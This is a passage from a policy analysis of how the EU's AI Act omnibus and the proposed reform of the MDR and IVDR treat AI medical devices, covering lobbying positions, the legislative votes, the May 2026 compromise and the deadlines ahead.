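The October signatories said that certification used to take nine to twelve months and now takes 12 to 24. They linked the slower process to delayed access to innovations, product withdrawals and supply problems. MedTech Europe's May paper adds survey results:

- About 60% of manufacturers name paperwork and the price of approval as the biggest obstacle to launching innovative products in the EU.
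- Over 70% have assigned extra resources to compliance with the device laws.
- One in three now gives the EU lower priority when choosing where to seek a first approval.
- One in two clinicians has had problems with the availability of devices since the MDR was introduced, according to a January 2023 survey by the BioMedical Alliance.

The manufacturers' account is broadly credible. An EU presentation from March 2026, published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026), reports strongly increased costs, longer certification times and the loss of some innovative and niche products under the device laws. It also reports improved safety and better evidence, which the manufacturers mention less. Doctors have noticed the problem too. EANM, the nuclear medicine association, asked lawmakers for more capacity at notified bodies and clearer guidance, neither of which depends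 on which section devices are in.

These figures measure the effects of the MDR and IVDR, the two device laws that manufacturers want to rely on without the AI Act. They do not measure the effect of the AI Act, because its high-risk duties do not yet apply to devices. If the device laws have doubled certification times, the obvious remedy is to speed up certification under those laws, which is the aim of most of the reform.

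When certification is already slow, an extra check can burden a company beyond the hours an assessor spends on it. In early December 2026, the AI Act's duties for devices were about 20 months away. A company that applied for a certificate then and faced a wait at the slow end of the range would receive it after the duties began, and would have to meet the high-risk requirements. It would therefore have to design for those requirements without finished standards, and perhaps without knowing whether its notified body would be qualified to check them.

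If the product detects disease better than existing methods, the wait also harms patients. The trials of AI in breast screening suggest that this harm can occur, but nobody has shown how many months the AI Act would add.

BVMed goes further and warns that many "established, safe and high-performing" devices could disappear from the European market. This seems too pessimistic for the first years, because models already on sale are exempt. But a significant design change ends the exemption, so it protects software, which makers update often, less than it protects a surgical instrument whose design stays the same. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities may cover public hospitals, which provide much of Europe's healthcare. If it does, some manufacturers might stop selling older products to those hospitals rather than pay to update them.

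### What the testing companies want

Testing companies have sided with the doctors. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act under the guise of the device reform. Conformity assessment bodies had also signed the civil society letter of 8 April. CPME (2026) called clear coverage by the Act essential for patient safety and public trust.

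The testers argue that a manufacturer should not be the only judge of its own product, and that an outside assessor needs specific requirements to test against. The questionnaire that notified bodies already use supports this, since many of its questions about data have no firm basis in the device laws.

Notified bodies also have money at stake, because manufacturers pay them for each renewal of a five-year certificate. In Germany's public register of lobbyists, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (Lobbyregister, 2026) lists the TÜV-Verband's aims for the revision of the MDR. These include patient safety and a working internal market, but also preserving independent third-party testing and recertification.

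MedTech Europe wants to abolish that fixed renewal, which it calls an artificial bottleneck. Its members pay the fees and lose sales while they wait, so their financial interest is as clear as the testers' but opposed to it. These interests don't prove either side wrong, but the testers' view of how many checks patients need and the manufacturers' view of how many are redundant both require independent evidence, which is scarce.

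Team-NB and BSI represent or run the organisations that would do the AI assessments, and both acknowledge problems with capacity or competence. These admissions are more persuasive than their general argument, because a business that wanted only to sell more assessments would have little reason to publicise such problems. However, both would also benefit from easier designation.

### How much would Section B save?

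How much manufacturers would save depends on what replaced the AI Act's requirements. If the Commission wrote all of them into the device laws, as MedTech Europe proposes, the maker of the nodule program would still have to examine its data, build logs, design human oversight and pay a notified body to check the results. Its lasting saving would be the cost of reconciling two differently worded laws. That saving would help small companies in particular, but it is probably a minor part of the total cost.

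BVMed's version would save more, because manufacturers could skip any AI requirement that the MDR already covers in general terms. The saving would be largest if lawmakers moved devices to Section B and the Commission then did nothing. In both cases, most of the additional saving would come from skipping checks. Manufacturers therefore can't promise that the move would both keep every safeguard and greatly reduce their costs.

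Lawmakers could remove much of the real duplication while leaving devices in Section A. They could adopt a common test for software updates and confirm that the MDR governs clinical investigations, and the Commission could use its new power to limit overlapping duties. Fixing the shortages of assessors and standards will take money and time under either section.

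## What have EU lawmakers decided so far?

EU lawmakers have made one binding decision about AI in medical devices. The AI omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the MDR and IVDR in Section A, so the high-risk requirements will apply to AI devices from 2 August 2028. The device reform could still reverse this. Parliament's Public Health Committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, but the law will change only if the full Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agree on the same text.

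Both laws follow the same procedure. The Commission makes a proposal, and Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it. Their negotiators then work out a compromise with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

### Two proposals with opposite answers

The Commission published the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It left both device laws in Section A but would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of the missing standards. As DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* explains, the duties for devices would have begun 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance existed, or on 2 August 2028 if that came first.

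Under this plan, if the Commission had confirmed the standards in January 2027, the maker of the lung nodule program would have had until January 2028 to comply. Manufacturers would usually have had a year to work with finished standards, but they would not have known the starting date beforehand. The duties could still have begun before the standards were ready, because the plan also set a final date.

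The device reform followed on 16 December and took the opposite approach to Section A. It would amend four regulations: the MDR, the IVDR, a regulation on the European Medicines Agency, and the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament's Public Health Committee leads on this reform, while the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees jointly led on the omnibus, so different groups of members worked on the same question within a few months of each other.

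Stephen Gilbert, who had spoken with the Commission before it published the reform, told Medical Device Network that he had not entirely expected the move. Many observers who wanted the AI rules in the device laws had resigned themselves to that not happening.

### Parliament votes to move devices

In March 2026, without waiting for the device reform, the two parliamentary committees in charge of the omnibus prepared compromise amendments that would delete Section A and move medical devices to Section B, Health Action International reported. This went further than the device reform, which would move only the MDR and IVDR, because Section A also contained the laws on toys, lifts and other products.

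Parliament's committees had voted by 20 March, when *MEPs Vote To Delay And Simplify AI Act Rules For Medical Devices* (Underwood, 2026) reported the result. On 26 March, the full Parliament voted against keeping AI medical devices under the AI Act, by a large majority according to Medical Device Network. CPME and HOPE had asked it to keep them there 16 days earlier. *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (IPN, 2026), a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, identifies the change as Amendment 44.

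Support for this one change may have been weaker than that majority suggests. The same set of amendments also set later starting dates for the high-risk rules and extended help for small companies to somewhat larger ones. A member who mainly wanted the delay had good reason to back the whole position, whatever they thought about medical devices.

Parliament also took this position without a formal opinion from its Public Health Committee, which normally handles medical devices. The committee report on the omnibus contains opinions from the culture and legal affairs committees and a letter from the transport committee, but nothing from the health committee. Members who specialise in health could still vote in the plenary and speak to their colleagues, but the vote would be stronger evidence of a considered view on medical devices if the health committee had examined the change first.

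The March vote did not change the law. It gave Parliament's negotiators a position to defend against the Council.

### The Council's position and the April letter

The Council wanted AI devices to remain under both the AI Act and the device laws, as the Commission had proposed in November. In their March letter, doctors and hospitals were therefore asking governments to do what they were already inclined to do, and Parliament to resist a change that had strong support there.

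On 8 April, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating, CPME joined a wider coalition of consumer groups, hospitals and healthcare services, conformity assessment bodies and academics. CPME reports that the coalition wrote to the Commission, members of Parliament and Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings. The coalition objected to removing medical devices and in vitro diagnostics from the AI Act, and raised similar concerns about many other sectors.

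Arguing for the integrity of the whole Act made sense at the time, because Parliament's amendment affected every product in Section A. The disadvantage for the doctors was that such a broad letter could not go into much detail about what patients would lose, and lawmakers could satisfy some of the signatories without doing anything for medical devices.

Annex I, which contains Sections A and B, then became one of the hardest points in the talks. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the annex delayed it, according to Mondaq.

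### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators reached a compromise overnight between 6 and 7 May. The Council's secretariat dates it to 6 May, while MedTech Europe, whose members had hoped for a different result, described an agreement "in the early hours" of 7 May.

| Question | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the device laws stand? | Section A | Section B | Section A |
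| Where does the machinery law stand? | Section A | Section B | Section B |
| When do the high-risk duties for devices begin? | A year after the Commission confirms that standards are ready, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The Council's position on medical devices prevailed, but Parliament got part of what it wanted. Machinery left Section A and was the only sector to receive a full exemption from direct application of the Act. The Commission also gained a power to limit overlapping duties for the products that stayed there. Mondaq lists medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among the sectors the negotiators had in mind when they agreed on ways to reduce overlap.

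The machinery exemption seems to have been a late addition to the law. The Commission's proposal would have amended only the AI Act and the EU's main aviation safety law. The title of the adopted omnibus also lists the Machinery Regulation, which negotiators had to change so that the Commission could add AI requirements to it.

MedTech Europe credits "sustained pressure from Germany" for the decision to exempt machinery but not medical devices. The group had just lost its own lobbying effort, but its explanation is plausible because Germany has a large machinery industry and a strong voice in the Council. It also suggests that the negotiators did not apply a single principle to all products. If overlap with a product law were enough to justify an exemption, device makers would have had at least as good a claim as machinery makers, because the MDR already requires more independent checks than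 most product laws do. Governments may have treated devices differently because of the risk to patients, or no large government may have pushed as hard for them.

### From the deal to the law

The member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 13 May, and the Council promised to accept it if Parliament adopted the same text. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

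Members voted on the whole omnibus, which also banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent and postponed duties in many sectors, so these figures don't show how many wanted devices in Section A. More than a quarter of those who took part abstained. Some may have thought the law weakened the AI Act too much, and others that it simplified the Act too little.

The vote settled Parliament's formal position on the omnibus. The resolution adopted that day, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), states that the new position replaces the amendments of 26 March. Manufacturers can still cite the March vote as a sign of what members would prefer, but it no longer has any legal role.

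The final regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Lawmakers hurried because the high-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as software that triages emergency patients, would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

MedTech Europe had used the same deadline to press for quick adoption of the omnibus, warning that the original obligations would apply before the standards were in place. The deadline was less urgent for most of its members than MedTech Europe suggested, because the rules for devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1) were not due to apply until August 2027. If the omnibus had been late, the manufacturers of those devices would have had another year to obtain a delay.

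### What changed for AI devices

Lawmakers gave manufacturers one more year to comply, moving the deadline from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The fixed date makes planning easier than the Commission's conditional delay would have. The law firm Taylor Wessing warned manufacturers not to treat the extra time as a pause, and advised them to build the AI requirements into their existing quality systems and technical files.

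The omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so features that only add convenience normally stay outside the high-risk rules. Under recital 7 in the Official Journal of the European Union, AI is not a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product, and the provider's stated purpose counts. Manufacturers therefore have some influence over how their AI is classified, but they cannot escape the rules by describing a dangerous feature as a convenience.

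Several smaller changes also affect devices:

- **Tests before sale.** Providers of high-risk products under Section A laws may now test them in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, alone or together with a hospital. They need a plan for the test.
- **Quality management.** All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies may meet parts of the AI Act's quality management duty in a simplified way. Previously only the very smallest could.
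- **Standards.** The compromise text asks the Commission to request, without undue delay, documents from the European standards organisations that combine the AI Act's standards with those for each product law.
- **Supervision.** The Commission's AI Office gained exclusive power over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not over systems related to products in Annex I. If a chatbot developer sold its own diagnostic device, national authorities would still supervise the device.

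The change on tests partly addresses BVMed's complaint about clinical investigations. The maker of the nodule program can test it in a hospital before showing it meets the high-risk requirements. But the recitals of the compromise leave other EU rules on such tests in force, so the MDR's conditions for clinical investigations still apply. BVMed had wanted lawmakers to say that the MDR alone governs these studies, but they did not.

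Device makers gain less from the relief on quality management than other small companies do, because the MDR requires them to have a quality management system anyway. Combined standards could help more, since a manufacturer could follow one document for both laws instead of comparing two. But the organisations that have to write them are already late with the basic standards for the AI Act.

### How can the Commission limit overlapping duties?

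The most important concession to manufacturers is a new power for the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties for products under Section A laws if the product law already protects people equally well. The Commission does this through delegated acts.

Under recital 5 of the omnibus, a delegated act must identify the products concerned, the duties it limits, and the conditions and extent of the limit. The product law must give an "equivalent level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights", and the AI Act's overall protection must not fall. The Commission can limit a duty only to the extent that the product law matches the AI Act, so it may have to keep part of an article and set aside the rest.

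Applied to the nodule program, this test would produce different results for different requirements:

- **Accuracy (Article 15).** This is a good candidate. The MDR expressly requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, and the manufacturer has to support its claims in the clinical evaluation. The Commission could accept that evidence for both laws.
- **Instructions for use (Article 13).** The Commission could limit the parts on purpose, performance and risks, which the MDR already covers in detail. It would have to keep the duty to make the program's output interpretable.
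- **Automatic logs (Article 12).** The MDR has no equivalent, so the Commission could not limit this duty.
- **Risk management (Article 9).** The manufacturer could rely on its existing process for risks to health and safety. The MDR's general requirements do not address fundamental rights separately, so that part would have to stay.

Human oversight and training data would be harder to decide. BVMed believes that most of the AI Act's concept of human oversight already follows from the MDR, while the German Medical Association considers human oversight too important to leave to the Commission. The device laws cover both topics mainly by implication. If the Commission treated implied duties as equivalent to express ones, it could remove much of what CPME and HOPE defended without moving devices to Section B. A court could overturn such an act, but only if someone brought a case.

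The power is also limited to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, according to the text of the new Article 2(13) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Articles 17 to 25 deal mostly with the manufacturer's quality management and records, and with the duties of importers and distributors. Article 26 is not included, so the Commission cannot use this power to relieve hospitals of their duties as deployers. It also cannot use the power to change which devices are high-risk.

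The delegated acts are due by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for devices begin. Taylor Wessing points out that manufacturers have to prepare for both sets of rules in full until the Commission adopts these acts. A missed deadline would therefore hurt manufacturers more than patients. Under Section B, a delay would hurt patients more, because the AI Act's requirements would stop applying before the Commission wrote their replacements.

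This difference in whom delay harms makes the power a reasonable compromise. Manufacturers can drop a duty that repeats an existing one, but only after someone shows that it does. The compromise may still disappoint them, because it would save them only the work of proving the same thing twice, which is a small part of what the AI Act requires.

### The device reform continues

The omnibus did not change the Commission's separate plan to move the device laws. On the day of the deal, MedTech Europe called the revision of the MDR and IVDR "the critical vehicle" for the concerns the omnibus left unresolved, and urged its supporters to contact their governments.

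The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises EU lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the wider reform of the device laws on 29 April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. The committee recognised that these laws had caused persistent problems in practice. Its opinion is not binding, and support for simpler device laws does not imply support for Section B.

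Oliver Schenk, a German member of the European Parliament, is the rapporteur, who drafts the responsible committee's position and leads its negotiations. His draft report for the Public Health Committee was available by early July. Pharma Deutschland's *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026) welcomed many of the draft's changes on behalf of the German pharmaceutical industry and described the revision as progressing well.

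The Internal Market Committee also gives an opinion on the device reform, and its draft opinion rejected the move to Section B, even though the committee had helped write the March amendments that would have moved devices there. The committee had supported those amendments, whereas a draft opinion is only the work of the member who writes it until the committee votes. In the meantime, Parliament had also agreed to a law that kept devices in Section A, and the committee had some reason to defend that law because it had just negotiated it.

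CPME and its allies used the draft opinion in their next letter, the *Open Joint Letter* (2026) of 15 July. They sent it to the commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Olivér Várhelyi, to Schenk and to a deputy ambassador at the Council. The signatories were CPME, HOPE, the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists, the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, and the digital rights group CDT Europe.

The doctors and hospitals asked lawmakers to delete four parts of the device reform: Article 4, which moves the device laws; the recital that justifies the move; and the two provisions that let the Commission add AI requirements to the MDR and IVDR later. They also asked the Commission's health department and its AI Office to coordinate better.

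The deletions make sense only together. If lawmakers removed the Commission's new powers but kept Article 4, AI devices would lose the high-risk requirements and the Commission would have fewer ways to replace them. The new power in the MDR also covers emerging risks and technologies in general, so deleting it, as the coalition asks, would remove a tool that could be useful for other new devices.

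The signatories also made a new argument, that reopening the question a few months after the omnibus deal "creates precisely the legal uncertainty" that the reform is supposed to remove. They have a point, because manufacturers that started to prepare for the AI Act after the deal do not know whether they will need all of that work. But the coalition is not quite right about who reopened the question, since the Commission had proposed the move in December 2025, five months before the deal. Lawmakers left two conflicting plans in place when they settled the omnibus, and the Commission did not withdraw its own.

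### What are governments doing?

The International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) reported that the member states were examining the reform in the Council at the same time, and described the negotiations in July as progressing rapidly. EU health ministers began a meeting in Dublin on 30 September. The TÜV-Verband asked whether politicians wanted to demand AI tests while deleting AI rules. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *TÜV-Verband warnt vor schwächeren KI-Vorgaben* also reported the association's warning.

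Formal Council meetings take place in Brussels or Luxembourg, so the ministers in Dublin could discuss the reform but not adopt a position on it.

The Council defended Section A in the omnibus, but it may not do so again. The same governments are involved, but telecommunications officials handled the omnibus, and they tend to see the AI Act as a single system that exceptions would weaken. Health ministers have to answer for slow certification and for devices that disappear from hospitals, so they may give more weight to the manufacturers' complaints, or they may listen more to their own doctors and hospitals.

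### The committee vote of 3 December

Parliament's Public Health Committee adopted its position on the device reform on 3 December 2026, Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported that day in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* ("EU plans simpler approval of medical devices").

The committee appears to have accepted some kind of exemption from the AI Act. The best clue is the TÜV-Verband's statement on the vote, in which the association criticised exemptions from the Act and said the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. The association had campaigned against taking devices out of the Act, so it would probably have welcomed a clear decision to keep both device laws in Section A.

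The warning does not establish how far that exemption goes. The committee may have accepted the Commission's move to Section B unchanged. It may instead have accepted the move with a deadline for replacement rules, as MedTech Europe proposed, or delayed the move until those rules applied, as the German Medical Association asked. It could even have left the laws in Section A and exempted devices from particular duties. These outcomes differ greatly for patients, so it is too early to call the vote either a defeat for the doctors or a full success for the manufacturers.

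### What happens next?

The next step is a vote on the reform by the full Parliament. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would take place in December. Members could still change the committee's text on AI.

Parliament's negotiators then have to reach a compromise with the Council. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026), published in July, these talks could start at the end of the year. After a plenary vote in December, most of the negotiation would take place in 2027. Legal observers were too optimistic when they earlier told Medical Device Network that lawmakers might finish by the summer of 2026, or by 2027 at the latest.

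Meanwhile, the deadlines in the AI Act continue to run:

| Date | What is due under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts that limit overlapping duties; at least one working AI sandbox in or shared by each member state |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance, with a template, for monitoring AI systems after sale |
| 28 January 2028 | Applications from existing notified bodies for designation under the AI Act |
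| 2 August 2028 | Start of the high-risk duties for AI devices |

If the talks last through 2027, much of this work will be done before anyone knows whether it will matter for medical devices. The Commission could adopt an act that limits overlaps between the AI Act and the MDR, and lawmakers could then move the MDR to Section B, where that act would have no use. Well before the talks are likely to end, the maker of the nodule program will have to decide what its software should record. Including logs from the start would be safer, because adding them later could mean changing a certified product.

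Notified bodies may also have to apply for designation before the reform is final. Their preparation would still be useful, because the Commission's proposal keeps the AI Act's criteria for them.

If Parliament and the Council cannot agree on Article 4, the AI Act will not change and devices will stay in Section A. This favours opponents of the move, as it did in the omnibus talks. But Article 4 is a small part of a large reform, and many doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want other parts, such as faster certification. A government that prefers Section A might concede on Article 4 to get a quick agreement on the rest.

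In the omnibus talks, the August 2026 deadline for the sensitive uses in Annex III pushed lawmakers to agree quickly. Device manufacturers that want to avoid the high-risk duties need a reform in force before August 2028. According to Taylor Wessing, a single set of rules would also depend on delegated acts and standards being ready by then. CPME and HOPE have less need for a quick agreement, since the law already gives them most of what they asked for.

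### Did the March letter make a difference?

The result of the omnibus matches the main demand of CPME and HOPE, but there is little evidence that their letter caused it. They addressed the letter to members of Parliament, who voted for the opposite 16 days later. The Commission had already kept devices in Section A in its proposal, almost four months before the letter, so the Council only had to leave that part unchanged.

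The starting date is also weak evidence of CPME's influence. Lawmakers chose 2 August 2028, the fixed date CPME had requested in February, but the Commission had already named that day as the latest possible start, and Parliament's March amendments also included it.

The letter could still have mattered less visibly. CPME and HOPE also sent it to the Council's working party on telecommunications, and the negotiators argued about Annex I for longer than they had planned. Public support from doctors and hospitals may have made it easier for a government under pressure from manufacturers to hold its position. Showing this would require records of the talks or accounts from negotiators of what changed their minds.

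The manufacturers' cross-industry statement in March had 46 signatories, compared with two for the doctors' letter. Parliament took the position the manufacturers favoured, but they still lost on medical devices. The machinery makers won, which MedTech Europe itself attributed to a government. The available evidence suggests that the member states' own preferences decided the omnibus more than either side's letters did.

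The influence of the later campaign is just as hard to judge. The Internal Market Committee's draft opinion agreed with the doctors on Section B, but it predates the July letter, which quoted it with approval. The March letter and CPME's proposed amendments came before the draft and could have influenced it, but so could the committee's wish to protect a deal it had just made. If the TÜV-Verband's criticism of the December vote is accurate, the doctors and their allies did not persuade the Public Health Committee to rule out exemptions from the Act, even though it was the committee most familiar with their work.
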